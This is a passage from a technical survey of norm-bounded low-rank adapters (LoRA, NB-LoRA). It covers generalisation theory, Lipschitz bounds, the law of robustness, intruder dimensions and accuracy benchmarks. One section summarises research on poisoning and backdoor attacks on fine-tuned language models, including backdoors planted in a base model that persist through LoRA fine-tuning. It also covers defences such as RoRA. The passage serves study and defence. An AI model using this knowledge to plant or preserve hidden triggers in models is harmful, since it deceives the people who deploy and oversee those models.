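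This is strong evidence against using a spectral norm to predict which of two ordinary networks will generalise better, but weaker evidence about the effect of capping the norm. In such a comparison, the norms vary as a side effect of settings such as batch size and learning rate, which can affect generalisation in other ways. The networks also started from random weights, whereas an adapter starts from a pretrained model.

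Work on fine-tuning suggests that distance from the starting point can predict generalisation error well when combined with sharpness. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) weights this distance by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The resulting measure correlated well with the generalisation errors of seven fine-tuning methods, though this is a small sample. Large movements in directions where the loss is flat add little to the measure. The result therefore supports keeping updates small where the loss is sensitive to them, but does not directly support a uniform spectral cap.

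### When a bound must cover every possible result

Every bound based on Rademacher complexity relies on uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to expected error for all functions in a family at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, constructed cases in which a trained model generalises well but no uniform convergence bound can show it, even if the family contains only models that training would produce. They also found that several norm-based bounds grew with the size of the training set while test error fell.

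The following example adapts their idea to fine-tuning. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one signal entry equal to 0.1 times the label, and a million random noise entries that form a vector of length 2. The base classifier gives the signal a weight of 10 and ignores the noise, so it favours the correct label by a score of 1. Fine-tuning on 100 examples then adds each example's noise vector, multiplied by its label, to the weights.

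On new inputs, the update is almost perpendicular to the noise and changes the score by only about 0.04, so the test error is zero. Reversing the noise in every training example gives an equally likely training set, but the update lowers each of its scores by about 4, from 1 to −3, so the same classifier is wrong on all 100 examples. A uniform bound must also cover this classifier paired with the reversed training set, so it must allow a gap of 1 between training and test error.

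On this sample, the classifier's error is higher than its true error, whereas the practical concern is training error that is too low. The objection might not apply to a bound that covers only the second case. It does apply to bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which stays the same when all the random signs are reversed and so limits errors in both directions equally.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) offers another solution, which is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained model and then bound the difference between the two. In the example, the base classifier can serve as the substitute. It doesn't depend on the training examples, and its scores on new inputs differ from the fine-tuned classifier's by only about 0.04.

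A norm cap would also avoid the failure. The update in the example has length 20. Because each input has a length of about 2, an update of length δ can change a score by at most about 2δ. A cap of 0.4 would limit the change to about 0.8, which is too small to reverse any of the base classifier's decisions, so training and test error would both stay at zero for the whole family. But the cap would also stop the adapter from correcting any mistake the base classifier makes by a score of 1.

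## Theory: why a tight bound can reduce task accuracy

A Lipschitz bound on a whole classifier need not reduce its accuracy, because dividing all the class scores by the same number greater than 1 lowers the Lipschitz constant without changing any prediction. A tight bound on an adapter can reduce accuracy, because the frozen base weight cannot shrink along with the update, so the adapted model cannot represent some classifiers.

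### Dividing the scores by a constant

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) argues that a Lipschitz bound need not limit the decision boundaries available to an ordinary classifier trained from scratch. Suppose a classifier has Lipschitz constant 50 and gives three classes the scores 10, 4 and −2. Dividing all its scores by 50 gives 0.2, 0.08 and −0.04. The constant is now 1, the first class still has the highest score, and any attack that succeeds against one version succeeds against the other. In a plain ReLU network, dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm and adjusting the biases to match also scales all the scores by a common factor. Capping every layer at norm 1 therefore excludes no decision boundary, provided that training can change all the weights.

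Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't prevent memorisation.

The argument fails for regression, where the size of the output matters. A function that must rise from 0 to 10 over a distance of 1 needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. Language models are an intermediate case, because their scores determine the probabilities of words as well as their ranking. If two candidate words have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 per cent. Dividing both scores by ten keeps it ranked first but lowers its probability to 55 per cent.

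### How the loss creates a trade-off

If bounded classifiers can represent the same decisions, their lower accuracy in practice needs another explanation. Béthune and colleagues trace much of it to the loss. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a score f(x), the cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x))),

where the temperature τ multiplies the score and is normally 1. (In text generation, "temperature" usually divides the scores instead.) Training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature τ is equivalent to training a τ-Lipschitz network at temperature 1.

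For example, suppose nine positive examples lie at x = 0 and one negative example lies at x = 1. A 1-Lipschitz score can classify all ten correctly, such as 0.5 at the first point and −0.5 at the second. But at τ = 1, the loss is lowest with scores of 2.34 and 1.34, which misclassify the negative example. Raising the score of the nine positive examples reduces their loss even when they are already classified correctly, and the negative example's score must rise too because the Lipschitz bound keeps it within 1 of theirs. When τ is above 2.83, the scores that minimise the loss classify every example correctly. At τ = 10, they are 0.61 and −0.39.

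An unconstrained network avoids this problem by enlarging its own scores. In one run on handwritten digits, Béthune and colleagues saw the spectral norm of the weights grow fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed near 99 per cent. With a Lipschitz bound, the user has to choose the scale of the scores, τ. On CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off with little overfitting when τ was low. A high τ fitted the training set better but needed more data to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2 per cent accuracy.

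As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified distance, counting it as negative for misclassified examples. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error rate close to one half even when the classes do not overlap.

### What the frozen base weight changes

Rescaling a fine-tuned model is harder because the adapter has to do it. To divide W0 + ΔW by c, the update must become

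ΔW/c − (1 − 1/c)W0.

Dividing the weights by c = 50 means cancelling 98 per cent of W0, which usually takes a large update of high rank. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023) splits a fine-tuned model into the pretrained function and a difference function, as Jia and colleagues do. Dividing the fine-tuned model by 50 would likewise require a difference function that removes most of the pretrained one.

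A cap on the update ΔW limits how large it can be relative to the pretrained weights W0. Suppose inputs have two coordinates and are equally likely to point in any direction. The pretrained classifier uses the sign of the first coordinate, so its weight is (1, 0), but the new task depends on the sign of the second. The weight needs to turn 90 degrees, and an update of length δ below 1 can turn it by at most arcsin δ. With δ = 0.5, the maximum turn is 30 degrees, and the classifier still gets at least a third of inputs wrong. With δ = 0.9, the minimum error is about 14 per cent. Once δ exceeds 1, the error can fall to zero, because the update can cancel the old weight and leave a small positive weight on the second coordinate.

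No loss temperature can help at δ = 0.5, because scaling the scores changes the weight's length but not its direction. Training a scalar multiplier on W0 would solve the problem in this example, but it would also let training weaken the pretrained behaviour that the cap is meant to protect.

### Approximating an ideal update under a cap

Wang and colleagues limit both the rank and the norm of the update. To see how the two limits interact, replace the task loss with the Frobenius distance from a known ideal update. The best permitted update keeps the ideal singular directions and the r largest singular values, clipped at the spectral cap δ. Its squared error is

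sum over i ≤ r of max(0, σi − δ)² + sum over i > r of σi².

No other choice of directions gives a smaller error, because the Frobenius distance between two matrices is at least the distance between their ordered lists of singular values.

Suppose the ideal update has singular values 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Limiting the update to rank 2 removes only the last value, so the error is 0.2. If the singular values are also capped at 0.5, the nearest update has values 0.5 and 0.5, and the error rises to √(0.7² + 0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.73.

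| Spectral cap | Singular values kept at rank 2 | Error at rank 2 | Error at rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

Once the cap is tight, extra rank recovers very little. The choice of norm also matters, because a spectral cap weakens the strongest directions first, whereas a nuclear cap takes the same amount from every direction and removes the weakest entirely. The capped update with singular values 0.5 and 0.5 has a nuclear norm of 1. If the nuclear norm is limited to 1 instead, the nearest update has singular values 0.8 and 0.2 and an error of 0.6.

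### When the weight error affects the task

If E is the difference between the ideal and the actual update, the layer's output for input x is wrong by Ex, so the effect of the error depends on which inputs reach the layer. In the example with a cap of 0.5, an input of length 1 along the first singular direction gives an output error of 0.7. If the task's inputs have no component in that direction, the shortfall there does not affect the output.

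A classifier can also tolerate some output error. In the final layer, an output error of 0.7 changes the gap between two class scores by at most √2 × 0.7, or 0.99, so an example with an ideal margin of 1 keeps its prediction. But a small weight error can cause a large output error when the input has a large norm. For a token vector of norm 64 along the third singular direction, the rank-2 error of 0.2 becomes an output error of 12.8. Real training would tend to avoid this by using the available rank for the directions that matter to the task, since it minimises the task loss and not the Frobenius distance.

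Many different updates may also work well for the task. Adapters in other layers can make up for one that has reached its cap. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the best fine-tuning solution has low rank and small magnitude, and a moderate cap would still allow that solution.

Khazem (2026), in *AdapterTune*, gives a formula linking approximation error to task performance, but only for a limit on rank. The adapters in that work are small modules placed after each transformer block, and the analysis treats them as linear. The excess risk is at most of order

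Lloss × Lhead × B × √(sum over i > r of σi²) + √(mdr/n),

where Lloss and Lhead are Lipschitz constants of the loss and the classification head, B limits the length of the inputs, m is the number of adapted blocks, d their width and n the number of examples. The first term measures what the adapter cannot represent and the second the error from estimating it with limited data. A norm cap would raise the error inside the first term, from 0.2 to 0.73 in the example above.

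The formula is too loose to predict accuracy. For a 12-block model of width 384 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the second term alone, ignoring constants and logarithms, grows from 0.86 at rank 8 to 2.4 at rank 64, yet measured accuracy rose by 0.37 points over that range.

### The law of robustness

A different argument for a trade-off concerns how smoothly a model can fit noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n independent examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1. Their theorem has four main conditions:

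- p parameters of limited size describe the family of functions, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of them. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere qualify, as do mixtures with a limited number of such components.
- The labels contain noise of average variance σ² that the inputs cannot predict.
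- The model fits the training data below the noise level, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε.

With high probability, every such model then has a Lipschitz constant of at least

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

apart from constants and logarithms.

The proof starts from the probability that a fixed function fits random labels. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L usually differs from its average by only about L/√d. To match labels of +1 and −1, it must differ from its average by much more than this on most of the n examples. The probability of this is about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like exp(p) separate functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, L must therefore be at least of order 10 with 10,000 parameters, or of order 1 with a million.

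The hidden constants are large. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit version with a leading factor of ε/512. With ε = 0.1 and an isoperimetry constant of 1, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant reaches 1 only when nd is about 26 million times the complexity term (p times a logarithm plus a small correction). Peter did not try to optimise these constants. The paper also extends the law to functions with several outputs and to some kinds of dependent data.

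Rescaling also limits what the law can show about classifiers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which rescaling doesn't change. If a classifier from a finite family of exp(p), with p at least n, has a training error below the lowest error achievable on new data, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) in high dimensions. A large average distance again requires p to be about nd.

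### The link to robust generalisation

The law relates smoothness to training error, whereas users want low error under attack on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address it for squared loss, without experiments. If an attacker can move each input by ρ, a function with constant L has an attacked training loss of at most

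(√(clean training loss) + Lρ)².

The attacked test loss can't fall below the noise level σ². For σ² = 0.25, a clean training loss of 0.09, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the attacked training loss is at most 0.16, so the attacked test loss is at least 0.09 higher. At L = 2, the bound no longer guarantees a gap. A smooth model that has fitted noise can therefore look robust on its training data and still do worse on new data.

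For arbitrary bounded inputs, More and colleagues derive that such overfitting requires L to be at least of order n^(1/d), the same bound that Wu, Huang and Zhang had found in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). When d is large, n^(1/d) grows very slowly with n. With 10,000 examples, it is about 22 for d = 3 and 1.1 for d = 100.

More and colleagues consider only functions with small attacked loss. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then depends on ρ and no longer grows without limit as n increases, which they interpret as a change in how the constant scales. However, these functions still fit the clean data below the noise level, so the n^(1/d) minimum still applies to them. For fixed ρ, the new bound is weaker than that minimum and is not evidence that a smaller constant is enough.

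### Why the law does not transfer directly to adapters

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness limits how closely a smooth model can fit noise in the training data, and fitting that noise need not help on new data. The law does not constrain a model whose training error stays at the noise level, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping. Halving the Lipschitz constant L halves the amount ε by which training error can fall below the noise level, but this may leave test accuracy unchanged or improve it.

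Several of the theorem's conditions also may not hold for a language model. The theorem doesn't apply if the labels contain no noise. Text consists of discrete tokens, and nobody has shown that the vectors representing them satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant, which is uninformative for standard attention because that constant is already infinite.

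Even where the conditions hold, the law's parameter count p includes only the adapter's trainable parameters if W0 is fixed before the fine-tuning examples are drawn, however large the base model is. But a small adapter may be unable to fit the noise at all. Peter notes that Wu, Huang and Zhang proved that fitting the data to ε below the noise level requires p to be at least of order nε², apart from logarithms. With 65,536 trainable parameters and ten million examples, ε can be at most of order 0.08.

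An update cap also does not set the Lipschitz constant of the whole model, which is the constant in the law. If the law requires a constant of at least 20 and the pretrained model already has one of 100, a small update could fit the new data without violating the law. The cap may still reduce accuracy because the update is too weak to redirect W0, as in the two-coordinate example.

### Predictions to test

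If a cap removes updates that the task needs, accuracy should stay level as δ shrinks and then fall once δ drops below the singular values the task uses. Raising the rank should recover little of the lost accuracy, while raising δ should recover most of it. The singular values of an unconstrained adapter give only a rough idea of where the fall will begin, because they may be larger than the task needs. A poorly scaled loss can also lower accuracy. If the test is repeated at several loss temperatures, any fall that remains at the best one is more likely to come from the cap.

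A tight bound should reduce accuracy most where the new task contradicts strong pretrained behaviour. Khazem's rank-limited adapters fit this pattern. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers very unlike the pretraining images, they scored 95.3 per cent with the smallest model, against 97.2 for full fine-tuning. Similarly, a small update may leave a backdoor in place.

A tight bound might raise accuracy when data are scarce or noisy. Suppose the best value of a single update weight is 0.4, and noise makes training return 0.9 or −0.1 with equal probability. Capping the weight's magnitude at 0.2 reduces the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.145. With cleaner data, training returns 0.45 or 0.35, and the same cap raises the error from 0.0025 to 0.04.

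In Khazem's CIFAR-100 experiments with the largest model, the adapters scored 91.2 per cent and full fine-tuning scored 80.7 per cent, a difference Khazem attributes to reduced overfitting. These results are only suggestive, because both methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited full fine-tuning badly, and the adapters had no norm cap.

A direct test would be to flip a fifth of the training labels, leave the test labels correct, and vary δ at fixed rank. If the cap reduces overfitting, the adapter should fit fewer of the flipped labels and score higher on the test set. If the cap is too tight for the task, accuracy should fall on both the correctly labelled training examples and the test set.

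## Measurements: what unconstrained adapters do to weights and robustness

Researchers have attacked ordinary LoRA adapters during training, measured how they change the weights' singular values and directions, and trained them on poisoned data and poisoned models. None of these experiments trains an adapter under a fixed norm limit. They can show which fine-tuning methods do better and which weight changes accompany damage, but not the effect of capping the update while keeping everything else the same.

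### Robustness during fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), attacked 231 models at many points during fine-tuning, including the end. They adapted ViT-Base, an image transformer pretrained on 14 million images, in seven ways to each of five classification datasets. A sixth dataset tested changes of style, such as from photographs to sketches. The attack could change each colour value by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. An input has 150,528 such values, so the change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.52. With a margin of 2, certifying robustness to a change of that length would require a Lipschitz constant below 0.93.

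On Caltech256, a dataset of photographs in 256 categories, clean accuracy reached about 90 per cent within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25 per cent near step 400, then fell to about 10 per cent by the end of training. It rose and then fell with every method, though it fell slightly more gradually with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

The early rise is unsurprising, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which starts low while the newly added parameters have yet to learn the task. Li and colleagues attribute the later fall to features that predict the label well but are easily disrupted by small changes to the image. A growing Lipschitz constant could produce the same curve. Li and colleagues did not report the norms of the updates, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

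The methods were compared by plotting every checkpoint's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy and measuring the area under the best combinations. A single checkpoint with 80 per cent clean and 25 per cent robust accuracy would give an area of 0.20 (0.80 × 0.25).

| Dataset | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Best method | LoRA's place among seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 (BitFit) | 2nd |
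| CIFAR-100 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 (BitFit) | 2nd |
| Caltech256 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.34 (Compacter) | 6th |
| CUB200 (birds) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 (Compacter) | 4th |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 (Compacter) | 3rd |

BitFit trains only the bias terms, and Compacter inserts small trainable modules between the frozen layers. LoRA beat full fine-tuning by area on four of the five datasets, but the areas have no error estimates and some differ by as little as 0.01. Early checkpoints also contribute to the area, although a user who trains to the end never deploys them. At the final checkpoints, robustness was low for all LoRA ranks from 1 to 20 and did not vary consistently with rank.

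Linear probing, which trains only a new final layer on the frozen network, had the smallest area on three datasets. Keeping the pretrained weights unchanged, as an adapter with an update bound of zero would, is therefore not enough for a good balance of accuracy and robustness. Linear probing also did worst on the changes of style, averaging 61 per cent accuracy against 73 per cent for full fine-tuning.

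Li and colleagues support their explanation with a calculation in which full fine-tuning lets a linear classifier rely on weaker, more fragile features. The calculation treats the frozen weights and the update as if they acted on independent noise, but both act on the same input. In their full fine-tuning case, the update equals the frozen weights, so it doubles every score without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

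### New dominant directions in the weights

Two models can do equally well on a task with very different weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the singular vectors behind the ten largest singular values of each fine-tuned matrix with every singular vector of W0. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The paper calls a vector an intruder dimension if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold. A vector can be an intruder even though the singular vectors of W0 span the whole space, because a vector spread evenly over 4,096 of them has a similarity of only 1/64 to each.

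LoRA created intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, and in the smaller RoBERTa-base at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never created them, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 when trained on mathematics.

After training on one task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both had learned the task equally well. At high learning rates, LoRA created many intruders and forgot more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.971 across the RoBERTa runs and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B, where 1 means identical rankings. Task accuracy had no statistically significant relation to the number of intruders in either model.

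A high learning rate might cause both the intruders and the forgetting, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also shrank the singular value of the top intruder in each matrix after training, leaving everything else unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, cutting this value to 30 per cent of the original reduced forgetting by a third and lowered task accuracy by 0.1 per cent. Shrinking singular values of similar size that belonged to pretrained directions made forgetting worse.

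This is good evidence that large intruders cause forgetting, and it comes close to testing a bound. But with a cap during training, the optimiser might make the same change through other directions or layers, and an edit after training can't show whether it would.

LoRA's scale s = α/r does not bound the update either, because A and B are free to grow. Shuttleworth and colleagues reached equivalent task performance with α = 8 and with α = 2r. At rank 256 these settings give scales of 0.03 and 2, yet α = 8 led to more intruder dimensions and more forgetting.

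The damage can build up when a user merges successive adapters into the same model. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, it lost earlier abilities faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and it lost the most at the lowest ranks. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, derived the opposite effect of rank in a simplified, exactly solvable model, where forgetting keeps growing with rank but the benefit to the new task stops growing once the rank matches the task's own dimension. Their model covers a single LoRA stage after the first task, so it leaves out the accumulation to which Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute their result.

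### A critical size for the update

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how large an update must be before an intruder appears. The threshold, θ, depends only on the singular values of W0. For a square matrix with p of them,

θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/p) × the sum over i of z/(z² − σi²),

and z is slightly larger than σ1. If the update's directions are unrelated to those of W0, an intruder should appear once the spectral norm of ΔW exceeds θ.

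For a large random square matrix scaled so that its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2, a rank-one update in a random direction raises the spectral norm appreciably only if the update's norm exceeds a threshold of 1. An update of norm 0.9 leaves the spectral norm at about 2, and one of norm 2 raises it to about 2.5. Weyl's inequality gives upper bounds of 2.9 and 4 for these updates, so an update in an unrelated direction adds much less sensitivity than the worst case.

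This makes θ a plausible choice for an update bound meant to limit forgetting, but avoiding intruders does not keep a layer's Lipschitz constant low. Updates along W0's leading directions can raise the spectral norm fastest, yet when Xie and Alanwar built such updates artificially, no intruders appeared at any strength.

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven language models, scaling each update up and down to find where the first intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two in 82 per cent of 9,840 cases. Giving every layer its adapter's median measured threshold did about as well, at 83 per cent, as they acknowledge, although this requires the measurements that the formula is meant to replace. Using σ1 as the threshold achieved only 71 per cent but ordered the layers slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against the formula's 0.66. The formula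 was more useful for telling which layers had intruders at normal strength. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it identified the layer with the intruder about 89 per cent of the time.

The formula works badly when a few singular values are far larger than the rest. Suppose the random matrix above also has one singular value of 20. The formula gives a threshold of about 20, but a random update of norm 3 still creates an intruder with the second-largest singular value, about 3.3. Leaving out the isolated value brings the threshold back to 1. In the real models, doing this raised the average rank correlation to 0.90 but made the predicted thresholds too low. The geometric mean of the two estimates was within a factor of two in 98 per cent of cases. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing their own results, but it did equally well on six adapters trained by others.

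Forgetting began near the measured thresholds. In a rank-256 mathematics adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, the median layer developed its first intruder at 1.74 times the normal strength. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at twice that and 15,562 at four times. Models differed greatly in how close they came to the threshold. With the same training recipe at rank 256, 91 per cent of Mistral-7B's adapted layers had intruders, but none of OLMo-2's did.

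The placement of an update can matter more than its total size. On Mistral-7B, Xie and Alanwar strengthened the update only in layers already past their predicted thresholds, and perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340. Adding the same total Frobenius norm in the other layers raised it only to 39. On Qwen and Llama, the gap was only about 1.5-fold. Even the Mistral result doesn't isolate the effect of crossing the threshold, because the layers past it may matter more to the model for other reasons.

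Full fine-tuning avoids intruder dimensions by spreading its update across many directions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the update covered roughly 385 directions per layer, and its largest component outside W0's leading directions was typically 0.5 per cent of the threshold. LoRA has to fit a comparable change into r directions.

Lowering α layer by layer to keep Mistral's updates below the threshold reduced forgetting by 62 per cent without harming task performance. However, lowering α uniformly worked about as well, and halving the learning rate reduced forgetting by 76 per cent. The original settings were too strong for this model, so the gain is not evidence that a norm limit works better than ordinary tuning.

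### Poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker may tamper with the training data instead of the test inputs. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning under two such attacks. Untargeted poisoning flips the labels of random training examples to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor attack adds a trigger to some examples and gives them the attacker's chosen label, so that the model gives this label whenever the trigger appears and otherwise behaves normally. The main tests used BERT-large, a language model with a width of 1,024, on six two-class tasks, with five runs of each.

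LoRA at rank 8 lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when some training labels were flipped. The gap was small on film-review sentiment but clear on two question-related tasks, and it widened as more labels were flipped. LoRA resisted backdoor attacks better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30 per cent on some tasks. Raising LoRA's rank made it more robust to flipped labels but less robust to backdoors.

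Liang and colleagues trace both effects to how LoRA begins training. The first step changes only B, whose gradient depends on an input x only through Ax. At rank 8 and width 1,024, the first update does not depend on 1,016 independent directions of the input, so a trigger that acts mainly in those directions is hard to learn. They argue that the same simplification makes it harder to keep wrongly labelled examples from affecting the others. The analysis assumes an infinitely wide network and only partly matched the results. It implied that the initial variance of A should affect both attacks, but the variance clearly affected only backdoors.

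Low-rank LoRA used a learning rate ten times higher than both high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, so some of the apparent effect of rank may come from the learning rate.

The previous section proposed flipping training labels to test whether a norm cap reduces overfitting. Liang and colleagues ran a similar test, restricting rank instead of norm, and the more restricted adapter did worse, so restricting an adapter does not always protect it from noisy labels. A norm cap could still have a different effect, because a rank-8 adapter without one can change the weights by any amount in its eight directions.

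### Backdoors inherited from pretraining

LoRA may resist learning a new backdoor, but it is poor at removing one already in the base model. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, planted backdoors in three language models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that still received the attacker's label on the film-review task, where the trigger was a single rare word. RoRA is their modified version of LoRA.

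| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13.8 | 99.7 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA | 33.7 | 100 | 2.3 |

Full fine-tuning did not reliably stop the attack either. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the attack still succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on every model.

The usual explanation for LoRA's failure is its low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions. Suppose a linear classifier receives a triggered input and scores the attacker's label 6 points above the correct one, while LoRA's update favours the correct label by only 0.1. The update would have to be more than 60 times larger to change the answer. More generally, suppose the update achieves at least a fraction ρ of the largest effect that its norm allows on this gap. For an input of length 1, multiplying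 the update by more than

σ1(W0)/(ρ × σ1(ΔW))

is then enough to defeat the backdoor. Luong and Chen give a lower threshold, which includes a factor for the backdoor's strength. But they assume only a minimum for that strength, and the guarantee needs a maximum.

In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of W0 in every layer. This is compatible with the evidence on intruder dimensions. In the example with a singular value of 20, an update of norm 3 was small relative to W0 but still created a new direction that ranked second.

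RoRA makes the update stronger in three ways. During training, it randomly drops 10 per cent of the pretrained contribution, which forces the adapter to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the adapter and W0's singular directions. After training, it rescales the update until its spectral norm equals that of W0. In the table's tests, clean accuracy was at most 2.2 points below LoRA's. RoRA was less successful on the grammar task when the trigger was a whole sentence. The attack still worked 60 per cent of the time on BERT and 75 per cent on RoBERTa.

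The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from strength. Enlarging an ordinary LoRA update eventually defeated the backdoor, but a multiplier of 128 also reduced clean accuracy. On LLaMA with the sentence trigger, random dropping alone cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 12.8 per cent, and adding the other two steps lowered it only to 11.9 per cent. The overlap penalty may also do less than Luong and Chen intend. If it covers all the singular directions of a full-rank square W0, it is the same as ordinary weight decay on A and B.

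RoRA's rescaling does the opposite of an update bound and, in the worst case, doubles a layer's spectral norm. Luong and Chen measured only clean accuracy and backdoor success, not sensitivity to other changes in the input. An update bound, however, can prevent the adapter from removing a backdoor. In the linear example, a spectral cap of 0.5 lets the adapter shift the gap between two labels by at most 0.71, so no amount of clean training could overcome the attacker's lead of 6.

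## Experiments: task accuracy, forgetting and distribution shift

NB-LoRA, which puts an exact cap on every singular value of the update, learns new tasks about as well as ordinary LoRA and works across a much wider range of learning rates. In an image model, it also forgets far less. The cap's contribution to these results is less clear, because NB-LoRA also changes where training starts and how far each step moves the weights.

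Papers on constrained adapters use "generalisation" and "robustness" for four different outcomes:

- Held-out accuracy is accuracy on new examples of the fine-tuning task.
- Accuracy under distribution shift is accuracy on the same task when the inputs come from a different source, such as sketches after training on photographs.
- Retention is how well the model keeps the abilities it had before fine-tuning, so it is the opposite of forgetting.
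- Hyperparameter tolerance is how little the results depend on choices such as rank, learning rate and training length.

Success on one says little about the others. An adapter that changes nothing has perfect retention but learns nothing.

Most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods. An exception is *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, in which Sawada and Goyal (2026) tested NB-LoRA alongside their own penalty.

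| Study | Constraint | Main outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | NB-LoRA: exact update bound | Held-out accuracy, hyperparameter tolerance, retention in an image model |
| Sawada and Goyal | NB-LoRA, with and without a reward for using more of the rank | Training fit, held-out prediction error, retention |
| Chen and Tan | HiP-LoRA: penalty on changes to the main directions | Held-out accuracy, retention |
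| Wi and Park | SCLoRA: clipped singular values | Task performance, retention |
| Zhang and colleagues | LARGO: learned radii | Held-out accuracy, accuracy under distribution shift |

### Mathematics and code

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on worked mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. In separate runs they trained on programming questions and tested on HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short Python programs. All adapters had rank 128, and NB-LoRA's nuclear norm was limited to 128. The baselines were ordinary LoRA, PiSSA and DoRA, which trains the length of each column of the adapted weight separately from its direction. They ran each method at three learning rates per model. The table gives the best of the three, averaged over the two tests in each subject.

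| Model | Subject | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA | NB-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 48.2 | 48.2 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Code | 58.3 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mathematics | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Code | 63.2 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | Mathematics | 41.7 | 41.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | Code | 46.6 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 |
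| Average | | 51.6 | 51.5 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

NB-LoRA beat ordinary LoRA by 1.4 to 2.2 points in three of the six rows and trailed it by 0.1 to 0.4 points in the other three. The figures have no error estimates, and because HumanEval has only 164 problems, one extra solution moves the code average by 0.3 points. With a well-chosen learning rate, the bound did not noticeably reduce held-out accuracy and may have raised it slightly.

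The differences are much larger at a fixed learning rate. These are GSM8K scores for Llama-2-7B:

| Rank | Method | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.0005 | Rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | LoRA | 52.8 | 58.3 | failed |
| 128 | NB-LoRA, spectral limit | 57.7 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| 128 | NB-LoRA, nuclear limit | 57.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
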